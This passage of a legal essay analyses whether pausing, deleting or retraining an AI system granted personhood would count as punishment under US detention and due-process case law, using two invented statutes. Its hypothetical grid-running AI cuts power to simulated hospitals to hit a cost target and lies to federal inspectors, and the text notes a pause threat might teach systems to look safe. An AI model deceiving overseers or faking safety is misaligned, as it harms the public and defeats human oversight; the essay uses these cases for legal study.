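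Alexander and Simon also argue that a system nobody could align with human values probably would not qualify as a natural person, so it would have no rights that could obstruct a shutdown. But a system might behave well enough to qualify and become dangerous later, and on their account the state cannot revoke natural personhood.

The critics have a stronger argument about deletion. Alexander and Simon concede that rights would make it legally difficult to delete a paused system, and that each dangerous system would still pose some risk. For example, someone could steal the stored weights, or an official could restore the system too soon. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how securely the government can store the weights, and a legal guarantee would not make them more secure.

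### Detention law as the model

Alexander and Simon look to detention law instead of the law on executions or justifiable homicide because a pause restricts a system's liberty without ending its existence. Their main models are quarantine and involuntary commitment. They cite *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), *Addington* and the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979) on commitment, and *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) on quarantine. They use the *Mathews* test to decide how much procedure a system should get. They mention pretrial detention as an example but do not discuss *Salerno*, and they cite *Hendricks* only in a footnote, as a precedent for confining people based on predictions.

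Commitment is an awkward model for the AI systems Alexander and Simon have in mind. Kansas could confine Hendricks because he had difficulty controlling himself. An AI system that met their criteria would be rational, autonomous and able to keep its promises, which makes it more like the woman with the diary than a psychiatric patient. Quarantine is a better comparison if the danger comes from a technical fault, such as a flaw that lets an outsider take control, but a worse one if the system has decided to hurt someone.

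Alexander and Simon treat preventive cases separately from "reactive" ones, in which the system has already done serious harm. A reactive case would lead to a trial with a higher burden of proof, and the penalties might include deletion. They assume that a preventive pause is not a punishment and do not discuss *Mendoza-Martinez* or consider whether a court might disagree. If a court ruled that the pause was a punishment, the system would be entitled to a criminal trial before the government could impose it, and pausing first and reviewing later would be unconstitutional.

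## Whether a pause would count as regulation

No court has had to decide whether pausing an AI system is a punishment, and the answer would depend heavily on how a legislature wrote the law. The two statutes in the table are invented, so applying the detention cases to them involves some guesswork. This section assumes that the law already gives an AI system the constitutional rights of a natural person.

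Suppose this system helps run an electricity grid. In safety tests, it repeatedly cut power to simulated hospitals to meet a cost target. When federal inspectors asked for its records, it lied and said it had kept none. The government could respond under either statute, and in both cases a judge would decide without a jury.

| | Statute A | Statute B |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for the pause | Clear and convincing evidence that the system will cause serious harm | A finding that the system deliberately deceived officials |
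| Finding of fault | None | Required |
| Stated aim | Protecting the public | Protecting the public and deterring other systems |
| Length | Until the system is safe to run, with a court review every 90 days | No limit |
| Weights and state | Kept | Kept |

### What the legislature intended

Statute A should pass the first stage of the test easily. Congress could call the measure a "protective suspension", place it among the public safety laws and have a technical agency bring the cases. A court would then accept that Congress intended a civil measure, and a challenge on the system's behalf would need the clearest proof that the measure was punitive.

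Statute B's stated aim makes it legally vulnerable. Under the US Supreme Court's *Ellingburg* decision, an aim of protecting the public would not make the statute regulatory if Congress also intended to punish. The government could reply that intending to deter is different from intending to punish, since the Court accepted in *Hudson* that civil penalties can deter. But the penalties in *Hudson* were fines and exclusion from an industry, not confinement. Justice Kennedy wrote in his *Hendricks* concurrence that when the state confines people, general deterrence is reserved for the criminal system.

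The deterrent aim and the finding of fault would together probably persuade a court that Congress meant to punish. Statute B would then be unconstitutional as written, because under *Mendoza-Martinez* the U.S. Supreme Court would require a full criminal trial before any punishment.

Congress could repair statute B by making deception a crime and providing a trial, but deleting the words about deterrence would be much easier. The system would then have to show by the clearest proof, under the seven factors, that the suspension was punishment, even though the suspension itself had not changed. It might do better under the due process clause, as the Guantánamo detainees have so far, because officials' public statements could still reveal the deterrent purpose after Congress removed it from the text.

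### Restraint and history

A pause is more restrictive than imprisonment because a paused system can do nothing, while a prisoner can still read, write to a newspaper and help his lawyer prepare. When the US Supreme Court upheld pretrial detention in *Salerno*, Rehnquist wrote that a court may "disable the arrestee" from carrying out a threat. A pause stops a system from carrying out a threat, but it also stops the system from doing anything else, including defending itself.

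The government would answer that the system feels nothing. Alexander and Simon point out that a human detainee at least experiences the detention and loses that part of his life, so a pause has no close human equivalent. But the first factor covers disability as well as restraint, and disability concerns what a person cannot do. A state that kept a dangerous man under anaesthetic for 90 days could hardly claim to have restrained him less than a jailer would. Part of the objection is that he would age and might be physically harmed, which does not apply to an AI system, but another part is that he would be unable to act for 90 days, and a paused system would be unable to act either.

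The first factor therefore points towards punishment under both statutes. Alexander and Simon suggest letting some systems run in a virtual world of their choice during quarantine, if they cannot escape it. Such a system would experience its confinement, as a prisoner does, but it might well prefer this to a pause because it could think and talk to its representative. For a system with its own projects, being unable to pursue them probably matters more than whether it feels confined.

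Nobody has ever paused a person, so the history factor depends on what a pause is compared to. The government would compare it to quarantine, which the Supreme Court had upheld by 1902, or to the confinement of people with dangerous mental illness, which New York authorised in 1788. The system's lawyers would compare it to banishment, a traditional punishment, because a pause cuts the system off from every community at once.

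The government might also compare a pause to seizing a dangerous machine. In *Ellingburg*, Kavanaugh contrasted forfeiture after a conviction, which is punishment, with the civil forfeiture in a 1984 case, where the government brought proceedings against a collection of firearms. That comparison would suit today's AI systems, which are property, but it cannot settle whether a pause is regulation once the law has recognised the machine as a person.

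Under Kennedy's reasoning about new measures in *Smith v. Doe*, the novelty of a pause helps the government. This is odd, because courts have the least experience with new restraints.

### Fault, deterrence and crime

Statute B requires deliberate deception, so it plainly involves scienter. Statute A does not, but the distinction is less clear than it was in Kansas, where the jury had to find a disorder rather than a criminal intention. The grid system is dangerous because of what it would choose to do, so the judge would need evidence about its goals, and the hearing would look rather like an inquiry into a guilty mind. Statute A should still pass this factor, because an intention to cause future harm is not guilt for a past act. If the danger came instead from a flaw that let an outsider take control, the system's goals would hardly matter.

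*Hendricks* helps the government less than usual on the aims of punishment. Justice Thomas argued that the Kansas Act was not a deterrent because the detainees lacked self-control, but the grid system can control itself. If it learns that courts pause systems like it, it can take that into account. Alexander and Simon rely on the same ability when they argue that a guaranteed restart would make systems more willing to accept a pause.

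This does not make statute A punitive, because a civil law may deter people incidentally. A quarantine law may discourage travellers from visiting an infected town, for example. But the government would have to argue that any deterrence was a side effect, and it could not use the Kansas argument that deterrence was impossible.

The side effect might not be welcome either. The threat of prison gives a burglar a reason not to break into houses. Statute A threatens to pause a system for being dangerous, but the system may not be able to make itself less dangerous, so the threat could mainly give it a reason to look safe.

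Statute B has a different problem because it names deterrence as an aim. A pause would not deter other systems unless they wanted to avoid it, so Congress has assumed that they will see suspension as a serious loss. That assumption weakens the argument the government would like to make, that a pause is mild because the system feels nothing and loses none of its lifespan.

The fifth factor, whether the behaviour is already a crime, also counts against statute B. Lying to federal inspectors is a crime when people do it, and a legal system that recognised AI persons would presumably apply the same rule to them. Otherwise, this factor would make every sanction against an AI system look more civil only because Congress had not yet written the crimes. Thomas's coffee fine shows the same flaw. Under statute A, the judge relies on simulations in which no real hospital lost power. The predicted harm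 would be criminal, but so is the harm that most preventive detention is meant to stop.

### Purpose and excess

Both statutes have a rational connection to public safety, since a paused system cannot cut off anyone's power. The connection would be weaker if identical copies kept running elsewhere, and a court might reasonably ask why the government had paused only one of them. Deception is also relevant to safety, because inspectors who cannot trust a system's answers will find it hard to tell whether it is dangerous.

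The argument would therefore be mostly about whether the pause was excessive. Statute A would be easier to defend if, like the Bail Reform Act, it required the judge to consider milder conditions first, such as disconnecting the system from the grid and letting it do other work. Alexander and Simon, drawing on human rights law, would require the least restrictive adequate measure. But American courts require only reasonable means when they classify a law as regulatory or punitive.

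The 90-day review offers less protection than it seems to. Thomas could argue that Hendricks would be confined only as long as his condition made him dangerous, because a man's condition may change. But a paused system's weights and state are the same on day 90 as on day one, so reviewers will find it just as dangerous every time unless somebody has altered it or something outside it has changed. For example, engineers may have found a way to make it safe, the hospitals may have installed better backup power, or new evidence may show that the original tests were flawed.

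If nobody works on these questions, the review becomes a formality and statute A is in practice as unlimited as statute B. Alexander and Simon suggest that the government might have a duty to look for a remedy. Such a duty would do more to keep the pause regulatory than more frequent reviews would.

Statute B provides no review. A government concerned only with safety would want to know when the danger had passed, so the omission suggests that the statute takes away the system's liberty as punishment for the lie.

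Statute A would probably survive the second stage. The restraint is severe and there is some deterrence, but these facts fall well short of the clearest proof. Statute B would be vulnerable even without its reference to deterrence, because the restraint, the finding of fault, the link to crime and the unlimited duration all point towards punishment.

### Danger without a charge or an illness

Even if a court classed statute A as regulation, it would still have to decide whether the statute satisfied due process, and the government's position on that question is much weaker. The defendants in *Salerno* faced criminal charges, and Hendricks had a disorder that impaired his self-control, but the grid system has neither charges against it nor such a disorder. Justice Thomas wrote for the Supreme Court in *Hendricks* that lack of control distinguished Hendricks from other dangerous people, who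 were perhaps better dealt with "exclusively through criminal proceedings".

In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), a U.S. Supreme Court majority refused to let a state hold a sane man indefinitely because he might be dangerous. Justice White wrote that allowing it would be "only a step away" from replacing the criminal system with confinement for dangerousness. No doctor had testified that Foucha would be dangerous. One had said only that he would not feel comfortable certifying that Foucha would not be, and Louisiana put the burden of proof on Foucha. Statute A is better on both evidence and burden of proof if the government must prove danger at every review, but it still relies on danger alone.

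The U.S. Supreme Court (2001) stated the requirement more generally in *Zadvydas v. Davis*, which concerned immigrants whom the government had ordered deported but could not send anywhere. The majority wrote that when preventive detention may last indefinitely, there must be "some other special circumstance, such as mental illness, that helps to create the danger". The detainees' immigration status was not enough, because it had nothing to do with whether they were dangerous. The majority read a time limit into the statute to avoid a serious constitutional problem.

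The government could look for a special circumstance in the grid system's design. Suppose engineers find that a training error makes the system disregard its other values whenever a cost target is at risk. That error helps create the danger, and if the system cannot overcome it, the error fairly closely resembles Hendricks's condition. But engineers could describe any harmful tendency as an error. If the only evidence of an error is that the system is dangerous, the definition is as circular as the one in Kansas, and the court has found no special circumstance beyond the danger itself.

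The government might point instead to abilities that people lack, such as the system's ability to copy itself. These abilities could make the harm far greater, and the majority in *Zadvydas* left open whether terrorism or other special circumstances might justify more detention. But many harmless systems would have the same abilities, so they do not explain why this system is likely to cause harm.

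Quarantine requires neither a criminal charge nor a mental disorder, so the government would rely heavily on comparing a pause to quarantine. The comparison fits well for a system that an outsider could hijack, but less well for the grid system, which would cut the power by its own choice and so has the same claim to be left free as the woman with the diary. Statute A treats the two systems alike, but a court might uphold it for the first and reject it for the second.

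Justice O'Connor's concurrence in *Foucha* suggests a possible amendment to statute A. Her vote was necessary to the majority, and she thought a state might be able to confine people acquitted as insane who had since regained their sanity, if the confinement closely matched a pressing danger. She stressed that prosecutors in such cases had already proved the criminal conduct beyond a reasonable doubt. Congress could similarly require proof that a system had done something harmful, without asking whether it was to blame. The judge could then rely on more than a prediction. But this would tie the pause to past wrongdoing, which would make statute A look more like statute B.

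Another solution is to limit the pause's length, since the rule in *Zadvydas* applies to detention that may be indefinite. In *Demore v. Kim*, the Supreme Court upheld the detention of deportable immigrants with criminal records during their removal cases, partly because it had a definite end and usually lasted less than 90 days. Statute A's 90 days are only the time between reviews, and a judge could renew the pause at each review. A fixed end date would make the law much easier to defend, but the government might then have to restart a system that was still as dangerous.

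### Deletion and retraining

Deletion would be very hard to defend as regulation. Governments destroy infected cattle and unsafe machines, but those are property. When a court orders a person's death, it is imposing a sentence for a crime, so history would count strongly against the government. The excess factor would too, because a pause prevents the same harm and can be reversed.

The government could argue for deletion on the ground that someone might steal the stored weights. That risk is real, but secure storage is an obvious alternative. Alexander and Simon note that Anthropic has already promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. They also doubt that a fair weighing of the risks would clearly favour deletion, especially when the harm is only predicted.

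Treatment helped Kansas show that its law was civil, so Congress could make statute A look less punitive by adding compulsory retraining. Yet retraining might do far more harm than the pause, since it could replace the original system with a different one. According to Alexander and Simon, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this kind of intervention "brainwashing"; they reply that some forms of education would not deserve the name. Under the seven factors, a court has little room to consider this harm except by asking whether the retraining is excessive.

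Due process offers more protection. Retraining, like the prisoner's transfer to a mental hospital in *Vitek*, takes away more than freedom from confinement, so it should require its own hearing. Engineers could also store the original weights and state so that a court could undo a mistaken order, a safeguard that is impossible in psychiatry.

### Justice Thomas's test

The test Thomas proposed in *Ellingburg* would separate the two statutes more clearly. Statute B imposes a coercive penalty for a public wrong, because it takes away the system's liberty for lying to inspectors. Deleting the words about deterrence would not help the government, because Thomas would disregard the statute's label and its stated aims.

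Statute A does not respond to a past wrong. Like the confinement of people likely to start fires, it is therefore punishment under his shortcut but not under his full definition. The full definition also has a serious gap. If Congress let a court delete systems based only on predictions, the deletion would not be punishment under that definition, because there would be no public wrong to redress. A court applying the seven factors could at least find the deletion excessive.

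### What the system would lose

If a court classes statute A as regulatory, the system loses much the same protections as a human detainee does, though some of the losses affect it differently. Congress could write new rules after the system was trained and apply them to it. Under *Hendricks*, a court would say that the law concerned present danger and was not retroactive. People can usually comply with a new rule by changing what they do, and so could an AI system if the rule concerned its conduct. But it could not comply with a rule based on a training method, because it cannot change how its developers trained it.

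In his concurrence, Thomas cites William Blackstone's complaint that the emperor Caligula wrote his laws in tiny letters and hung them on high pillars. Blackstone thought retroactive laws were even more unreasonable, because nobody could have known about them before acting. The same objection applies to a rule about training adopted after the training took place, even if a court calls the resulting pause civil.

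Officials could also use the system's logs and internal states against it. Terry Allen had to talk to the state's psychiatrists, but he could lie to them. An official who had the grid system's weights and state could run a copy in isolation and question it thousands of times, or examine its internal activity directly. Alexander and Simon describe the science of interpreting such activity as in its infancy, so it is unclear how much examining it would reveal.

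A criminal label might not prevent these searches. The privilege against self-incrimination covers what the state compels a person to communicate, but not physical evidence such as a blood sample. A copied internal state could plausibly count as either compelled communication or physical evidence.

The loss of the privilege against self-incrimination would matter more under another part of Alexander and Simon's proposal, in which AI persons would promise to report any dangerous goals they detected in themselves. If the law classed a pause as civil, that report could be used as evidence for imposing one, much as L. O. Ward's report of his oil spill led to his penalty. Alexander and Simon leave open how the law should treat a system that fails to report and then causes harm. A system that detected a dangerous goal might therefore have to choose between reporting it and being paused, and staying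 silent and risking punishment. The privilege exists partly to spare people that choice.

If a judge refused to pause the grid system, or restarted it after a review, the government could seek another pause using the same test results. Ordinary civil rules against reopening a decided case would give the system some protection, but the government could argue that the danger it poses today is a new question. An acquittal in a criminal trial, by contrast, would be final. The pause also would not count as punishment, so even after the system had spent years suspended, prosecutors could still charge it with lying to the inspectors.

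The system would also have no constitutional right to a jury. This may be the smallest loss, because jurors who depend on the grid might be more willing than a judge to switch the system off. But a jury would take the decision away from officials who would be blamed for a blackout and might prefer to pause every system that worried them.

### Whether due process would be enough

A supporter of statute A can accept all these losses and still defend it. Criminal procedure is slow and demanding partly because its mistakes do such serious harm, and Kansas could never return the years it took from someone wrongly confined. If the government pauses an AI system by mistake, the system can resume the sentence it was writing, with no memory of confinement. Under the *Mathews* test, a smaller loss calls for less procedure, and a government trying to keep hospitals supplied with power has good reason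 to act quickly. On this view, the system would need only a representative, a prompt hearing before an independent judge, written reasons and regular reviews, with the burden of proof always on the government.

This argument is persuasive for a pause of a few weeks. For a longer one, it depends on somebody discovering the mistake, and the system, which is the party most likely to point it out, cannot do so while paused. A human detainee can file petitions, complain to visitors and show by his behaviour that the prediction was wrong, but a paused system cannot produce any new evidence about itself. Its representative must find evidence elsewhere.

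Some changes to statute A would help. The court could run the system in isolation during the hearing so that the system could explain its test results and instruct its representative. This would be essential in a criminal case, because a state may not try a defendant who cannot understand the proceedings. The statute could also give the representative the right to commission new tests on a copy of the system, and could end the pause automatically if the government missed a review.

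Even with these changes, the argument from reversibility applies only to harm that a restart can undo. It does not justify the government in forcing a system to supply the evidence against itself, deleting the system, or retraining it in a way that overwrites the only copy.
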